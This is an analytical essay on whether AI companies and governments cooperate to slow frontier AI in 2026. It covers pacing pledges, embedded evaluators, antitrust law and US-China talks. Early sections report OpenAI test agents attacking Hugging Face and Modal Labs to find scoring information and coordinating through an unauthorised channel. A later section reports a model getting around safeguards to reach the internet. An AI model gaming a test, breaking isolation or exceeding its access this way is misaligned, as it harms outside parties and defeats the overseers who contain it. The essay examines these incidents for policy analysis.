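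In 2023, Anthropic promised on its own to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it made that pledge conditional, no longer committing to pause while competitors were close behind. OpenAI called for cooperation without committing itself to a slowdown. According to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025), the company wanted frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the race between them.

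At that point the danger was still mostly a forecast. It became more concrete in the summer of 2026, so comparing how the companies behaved before and after that summer gives a rough test of whether their cohesion increases with the threat.

### The Hugging Face incident and the call to slow down

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on the test and also attacked Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

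METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent two staff to investigate with a researcher from another nonprofit. The three reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, and less for the answers.

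These findings deserve some caution. The investigators spent only six days on site (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Nobody had asked for the attacks, so they are still a clear case of misalignment. They weren't a loss of control in the strictest sense, because OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew what they were doing.

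By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists chief scientists, company co-founders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not promise to slow down in the meantime.

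Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. That is one executive's forecast, and he gave no calculation for it. His plan had three steps:

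- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of those rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

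Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. He said the company did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to maintain internal safety controls and bring in outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. Trump had rejected a slowdown and the accord did not require one, so he had little reason to object.

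### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies that promise to slow down need a way to check on each other. Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential for this and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. If the companies are in a stag hunt, where each will slow down only if it expects the others to, a trustworthy report that one is slowing down makes it easier for the rest to follow.

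Six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Two other evaluators, the nonprofit SecureBio and a unit of the consultancy Accenture, have more limited access.

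The companies were at first reluctant to offer such terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a real difficulty because the details that make a model valuable may also be the ones an evaluator needs to judge its dangers.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators will see some unreleased models, source code and training data. One of Apollo's tasks is to judge whether the models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this.

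OpenAI gave evaluators less access than Altman's promise had suggested. It approves which employees Apollo may speak to, and METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

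The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitment under the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. That seems right. Anthropic has come closer, but it also withholds information, and both companies choose who evaluates them. Even full access to both would tell the public little about what Google, Meta or SpaceXAI was doing.

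### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limiting the most advanced AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. Public agencies or licensed outsiders could block the training or release of an unsafe model, and developers would have to meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable.

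The most unusual element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for this work, and an agency could extend the wait. Gupta writes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

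Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exception for safety research. If a developer trained a new frontier model every six months, 14 days would be about 8 percent of the time between models, and 90 days would be about half. The practical effect may be smaller, because the rule restricts only the newest model and the developer can presumably keep using the previous one. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not ready.

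In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

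They don't specify where that first limit should be, who would check whether developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that OpenAI's proposal leaves the decision to agreement among developers, while Anthropic's leaves it to the law.

OpenAI does not oppose legislation, however. Altman welcomed a federal framework in September, and OpenAI had published its own in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's framework for giving far more detail on overriding state laws (preemption) than on how to measure danger or choose assessors. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

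The proposals differ on what would happen if one company refused to cooperate. The law Amodei proposes would let the government stop that company, while OpenAI's standards would leave the others able only to criticise it or abandon their own restraint. Abandoning restraint would harm everyone if the danger is as serious as both companies think.

### What the companies have actually done

The main steps since July 2026 were of different kinds:

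| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse Amodei's essay | Statement |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, and OpenAI follows | Matched promise |
| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Unilateral act |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Matched promise |
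| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | Unilateral act, largely keeping a promise |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four evaluators | Unilateral act, partly keeping a promise |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay and a 14-day wait | Unilateral act |
| 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI propose limits for the industry | Statement |

None of these steps is a joint binding rule. After the summer, the companies moved from statements to actions that required greater sacrifice, as one would expect if a greater threat makes them more cautious. But each company made its own decisions about pauses and delays, so this is better evidence of caution than of cohesion.

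No company has publicly renounced the accord, but this is weak evidence of cohesion because the accord is only two months old and requires little. Nobody has joined an agreement to slow down, so there is no evidence yet about whether members would stay in one.

There is better evidence that companies are willing to make sacrifices. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". Brockman also said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much money or time OpenAI lost through either measure.

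OpenAI might have paused in September even if it had no rivals. Business Standard reports that the pause followed an incident in which one of the company's models got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A sensible company would stop to repair such a system in its own interest, so the pause looks more like what Keohane called harmony than like cooperation.

Anthropic's delay is somewhat stronger evidence, because it did not follow an incident and will last at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. But the delay is also meant to protect Anthropic's own model from theft, which would be in its interest anyway.

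Compliance is harder to judge because developers have made no joint decision on how fast to proceed. The evaluators are the closest thing to one, and OpenAI has so far done only part of what Altman promised.

No AI system is known to have offered any of these companies a side deal. However, a company can profit from the danger without such a deal, by using its newest models to build the next ones while its rivals hold back. Only Anthropic has announced a waiting period, so any other company that does this isn't breaking a promise. Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That may be consistent with what he meant, since he never said how much Google should slow down.

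### Competition without a common yardstick

Companies that slow down risk losing customers, engineers and investors, but they may also gain some. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract talent. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but the main evidence for the account is Amodei's experience.

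Amodei admits that the race to the top works best if Anthropic leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to build superintelligence as well as to build it carefully, which does more harm than good if even the most careful company is not careful enough.

Stock listings could make restraint harder, because shareholders usually buy into fast-growing companies expecting them to keep growing. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Gupta reports that they rose about 9 percent on the day the company announced the training delay, so investors evidently weren't alarmed. But one day's trading is weak evidence of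 how they would react if a year's delay let a competitor overtake Anthropic.

The companies also have no agreed measure of a model's capability, which they would need before they could limit capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and better models have lower perplexity.

Figures from different companies are hard to compare, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. One reason is that models divide text into pieces in different ways. Two models that give a passage the same probability predict it equally well, but if one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, the first could have a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. The companies could avoid this problem by measuring the error per letter on a text that none of them had used in training.

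Perplexity would still miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become more dangerous while its figure stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from internal code. Still, publishing them gave competitors sensitive information, and according to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. A rough measure that every company accepted could be more useful than a better one that each interpreted differently. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment cooperated only when they knew where the limit was.

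### Whether a joint slowdown would be legal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself, even in the hope that others will follow, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with competitors to do so. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to train a more powerful model for a year, a court could treat this much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

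Good intentions are not a reliable defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept that competition was itself dangerous. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled. AI developers would have a better reason for delay than the carmakers had, but both cases show why the developers' lawyers would be nervous about agreeing to one.

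Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection by requiring courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition before ruling it illegal. If the venture's members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount.

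That protection would not cover a joint slowdown. With narrow exceptions, the act excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably test each other's models under it, but it would not protect an agreement that neither would train a larger one. Before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

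Congress could exempt specified agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that cooperate under voluntary agreements sponsored by the government, and federal officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. An AI exemption could require official approval of each agreement and prohibit companies from discussing prices. It would make a slowdown legal, but the companies would still have to agree on one, and someone would have to enforce it.

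Antitrust law is a bigger problem for OpenAI's proposal than for Anthropic's. Standards that competitors set among themselves are the most likely to violate it, at least if they limit what a company may build. A company that waits 90 days because a statute requires it to is not conspiring with competitors. But Anthropic's proposal needs Congress to pass a demanding law, which may be harder than obtaining an antitrust exemption.

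### Why the companies have converged

Amodei says that he changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and how fast AI was improving itself. Altman told interviewers that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". If they mean it, fear of losing control explains why they now support pacing. The timing only partly supports this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows that Amodei already wanted the government to have that power in June, and OpenAI was calling for shared principles in 2025. The incident cannot have caused those earlier positions, but it may well have caused the pauses and the evaluators, which came later and required greater sacrifices.

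Another explanation is that the companies expected regulation and wanted to influence it. The Trump administration had already suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and delayed part of an OpenAI release, according to Fortune. In September, with elections approaching, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

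OpenAI's conduct since then fits this explanation fairly well. It linked its evaluators to its commitment under the White House accord and did roughly what the accord required. It announced the evaluators in the same week that California sued it over 80 alleged incidents of lost control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Anthropic's conduct fits less well, because a company trying to escape regulation would not normally ask for a government veto over its own models.

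Critics reply that large companies often welcome rules that keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. After the employees' letter, some asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut others out of the market. He also complains that Amodei has no plan to restrain the officials who would control the off switch.

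Amodei has answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effects of regulation depend on its content, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Rules that apply only to the largest developers do spare most start-ups, but they could still discourage a start-up that hopes to become that large. Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model without a law, although only eleven weeks later and while asking for legislation on the same day.

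A stronger version of the cartel criticism is that leading companies might profit from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Imagine two developers that each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from the other. If both cancel, each saves $10 billion and keeps roughly the customers it has. They would then have good reason to cancel and say they did it for safety. A joint delay is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than one company delaying alone.

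The incumbents' advantage does not easily explain why Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of everyone else, and a company that is behind should dislike rules that preserve the current order. But it would benefit if the leaders slowed down and it did not, and endorsing an essay is an easy way to encourage them to slow down.

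The companies also share a Chinese competitor. In Amodei's plan, developers in democratic countries coordinate before any global agreement, and he supports export controls that keep advanced chips from China. The rivalry helps explain who belongs to this proposed coalition, but not why its members want to slow down, since fear of China is usually an argument for going faster.

Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down alone. He says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, but he hopes that pacing will gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Slowing down for that long would use up the whole lead and usually more, so his plan needs either export controls that hold China back or an agreement that includes it. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Sanders a ban on superintelligence, want to go much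 further. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Several of these motives probably act together, and they may differ between companies. Fear of losing control seems to explain Anthropic's recent conduct best, because the company delayed a model without a new incident and asked for rules that would bind it. For OpenAI, fear and political pressure are harder to separate, since its largest pauses followed its own accidents and its evaluators arrived during a legal and political crisis. Musk and Hassabis have mostly made statements, which are consistent with almost any motive.

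The companies' behavior would be more informative if their motives favored different actions. If Congress lost interest in AI while the models kept misbehaving, companies that feared regulation would relax, but those that feared losing control would not. If independent tests showed that researchers could reliably control the most capable models, a company that feared losing control should accept looser rules, while one protecting its market would find new reasons to keep the existing ones. If a Chinese developer caught up, companies united mainly by rivalry with China would be the first to abandon pacing.

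Anthropic will face a smaller test in January 2027, when it must decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training. The test would be more convincing if Anthropic published its conditions for starting in advance and let METR report whether it had met them. Starting on time would prove little, since the work might really be finished. A further delay while Google kept releasing models would be hard to explain as marketing, and even harder to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

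## Whether states will unite against AI or against each other

American companies could slow down together for a while without China, but their government would probably want them to speed up again once China began to catch up. How long a slowdown lasts therefore depends on what governments fear most. Governments have begun building two coalitions. In one, the United States and its partners use laws and licences to try to keep advanced technology from China. In the other, the United States and China would cooperate to keep AI under human control, but so far they have mostly just promised to talk.

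### What the United States asks of its partners

China has plenty of engineers and electricity, but it has trouble getting the chips that train the largest AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC's most precise machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. A few countries can therefore hold China back if they act together. As in De Jaegher and Hoyer's defence game, the least reliable member matters most, because one supplier that keeps selling can undo much of what the others achieve by giving up sales.

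In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration isn't binding, so most of the practical effect comes from the export controls.

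Members mainly give up sales. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. Washington has also pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own, but both have been reluctant.

Confronting China also invites retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

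On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company can therefore presumably equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can, even though Singapore signed Pax Silica.

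Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build any data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he means it, the United States will withdraw one of the best rewards it can offer partners such as the United Arab Emirates, which joined partly in the hope of hosting American computing power.

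In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-tier AI chip, in return for giving the US government a quarter of the revenue. If Washington asks a Dutch minister to give up sales to China, the minister could reasonably call this a side deal with China.

### Opposition to China as an identity

Members of a group defined by whom it opposes don't have to agree on much else. Amodei's plan to coordinate democratic countries first relies on something like this negative identity, in this case "democracies against China". But the actual coalition doesn't fit that description, because Pax Silica includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, and Brazil and Indonesia now need licences even though they elect their governments.

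The members also differ in how dangerous they consider China. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and depends on American protection. The Netherlands is far from China and sells a lot to it, and Singapore trades heavily with both China and the United States. Coser thought that outside conflict unites a group only if its members see the danger as facing all of them, and most of these governments don't see China as a danger to them all.

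Trump doesn't consistently treat China as an opponent either. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he called Xi his friend and said they would never have a problem while both were in charge. Ten months earlier he had threatened eight European allies with tariffs over Greenland. It is hard for a coalition to define itself by opposition to China when its leader is friendlier to China than to some of the coalition's members.

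Opposition to China probably works better inside the United States, where it helps politicians justify export controls. Foreign members have more practical reasons to stay, such as access to American chips and military protection. Such reasons can be enough to hold an alliance together, as they were for the American treaties with Japan and South Korea after the Cold War. Defining the coalition by its opposition to China could still do some harm, because Zhong and colleagues found that people who defined themselves by what they were not disparaged outsiders more. Here the outsider is China, whose help a coalition against AI would need.

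### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Before the September meeting, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the meeting, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other and on a regular dialogue. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.

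The White House did not say when the US-China communication channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested some topics for the dialogue, including autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

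Such a channel could be very useful. OpenAI took nine days to conclude that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have spent those days wondering whether the American government was attacking it. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but only if China believed it. A government that had ordered a real attack would also have reason to blame a runaway AI system, so a warning would need technical evidence, which might reveal secrets about the model.

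Bessent was careful not to promise too much before the Shenzhen meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

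After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails", again without details, and gave one reason: the technology "may be too super". KJZZ calls this a significant change from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he had just replaced the White House's cyber director because of a series of technical outages.

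In agreeing with Xi that AI should not be autonomous, Trump seems to be responding to a growing threat, but only as far as he can without giving up much. He said in the same week that he would not allow strong regulation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he is open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", which a serious slowdown might well do.

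Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control but not military limits. The report adds that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions but is much vaguer.

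Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel by the end of November, so their cooperation against loss of control is mostly an intention.

### How each coalition weakens the other

Chinese state media treat pacing as part of the American effort to contain China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the state-run China Daily, which called the executives' September agreement "a response to Chinese competition" and to pressure from Washington. It compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China was "not quite global".

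China Daily has an obvious interest in this reading, and it plays down the last step of Amodei's plan, seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. But the suspicion is plausible, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, and democracies could slow down more safely if China could not catch up in the meantime. The China Daily article also calls for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone, and Chinese regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control. The Chinese government may therefore take the danger seriously while doubting American motives for raising it.

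Chip controls also affect what each country would want from a joint slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner of a race to superintelligence gets 30 and the loser gets nothing, but there is a 40 percent chance that the winner loses control and both get nothing. A joint slowdown is worth 20 in total. If both countries are equally likely to win, racing is worth 9 to each, so both should prefer a slowdown that gives them 10 each.

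If chip controls raise the American chance of winning to 80 percent, racing becomes worth 14.4 to the United States and 3.6 to China, so the United States no longer wants an equal deal. A slowdown that gave the United States 15 and China 5 would still leave both better off than racing, but China would have to accept second place and trust the United States not to exploit its lead later. In this example, the controls shift the concessions to China without changing the total gain from slowing down. This gives some support to negotiating from strength, although a proud and suspicious government may reject a deal even when it is better than no deal.

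American chip controls may also make a slowdown harder to verify. If Chinese developers relied on Nvidia, outsiders could estimate their computing power from its deliveries. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips. Inspectors would find it much harder to count chips that Chinese factories make and sell at home. However, China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls, so they are not the only cause of this shift.

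Friendlier relations with China can weaken the American coalition. Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Governments that have given up sales at Washington's request may wonder why they should keep doing so. China has good reason to encourage such doubts. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's unusual hospitality in Shenzhen as perhaps his best strategy for stopping further controls. His approach resembles the wedge strategies that Crawford studied, with the coalition's leader as the target.

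So far the two coalitions have coexisted. The latest chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi discussed guardrails. China had threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Yet in its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. This is some evidence that restricting chips doesn't rule out talking about safety. It doesn't show much about whether China would agree to slow down under the same restrictions, because nobody in Shenzhen asked it to.

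### Britain's proposal for a wider agreement

Britain signed Pax Silica, but it also wants an agreement that includes China. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves highly uncertain. They thought AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

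The letter also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute works closely with these models, so this is an informed judgement, but it's still a forecast. Its access depends on the companies. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

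Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact". He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on it when Britain hosts the group's summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
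- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit how capable a model may be, which makes the compact easier to sign but less useful against a system too capable for anyone to control. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026.

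The G20 has suitable members, since it includes the United States, China and Russia. But it works by consensus, so any of them could block the compact. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China is more open to international rules but wants the United Nations at the centre of them.

Britain can offer the others expertise through its AI Security Institute. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 2026, the British institute agreed to work more closely with Germany and Australia. Countries like these three can develop good tests together, but they can't stop an American or Chinese company that fails one.

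The main steps by governments differ greatly in how firmly they bind anyone:

| Step | Who has accepted it | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of 16 November | United States | Enforceable law |
| Pax Silica | United States and its partners | Non-binding declaration |
| Incident channel and dialogue | United States and China | Commitment without public details |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says Xi agreed | Stated intention, no text |
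| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Reported understanding, no text |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Proposal for 2027 |

The only enforceable step is an American restriction on what China can buy. It didn't need China's consent, and the American government can punish companies that break it. Cooperation against loss of control of AI needs at least two governments to accept limits, so it was always likely to move more slowly. Its slower progress doesn't by itself prove that governments fear each other more than they fear AI.

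### Which danger should come first

Bessent gave the clearest official ranking in June, when he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said the best defence against attacks using AI was for American developers to stay at the frontier. He was wrong to claim that any such attack came from Chinese models, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

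A better argument for putting the rival first is that a country that has fallen behind cannot make the leader adopt safe methods. If American companies are ahead, they can use some of their lead for safety research, but if a careless Chinese company is ahead, its mistakes could harm everyone. The United States could therefore make a disaster more likely by slowing down alone. This argument works only if the leader uses its lead for safety. Anthropic's planned delay of at least six weeks is a small example, but Trump's opposition to strong regulation means other companies need not follow it.

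The argument for putting loss of control first is that beating China would be worthless if the winner could not control what it had built. Countries have recovered from foreign domination, as Poland did after 1989, but they might never recover from a superintelligent system that nobody could stop. MIRI bases its case for a joint halt on this argument. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote a 2025 proposal with Hendrycks and Schmidt that started from the danger of a rival state, but in November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The weakness of this argument is that nobody has yet seen such a system, so a government could give up a real advantage to avoid a danger that never comes.

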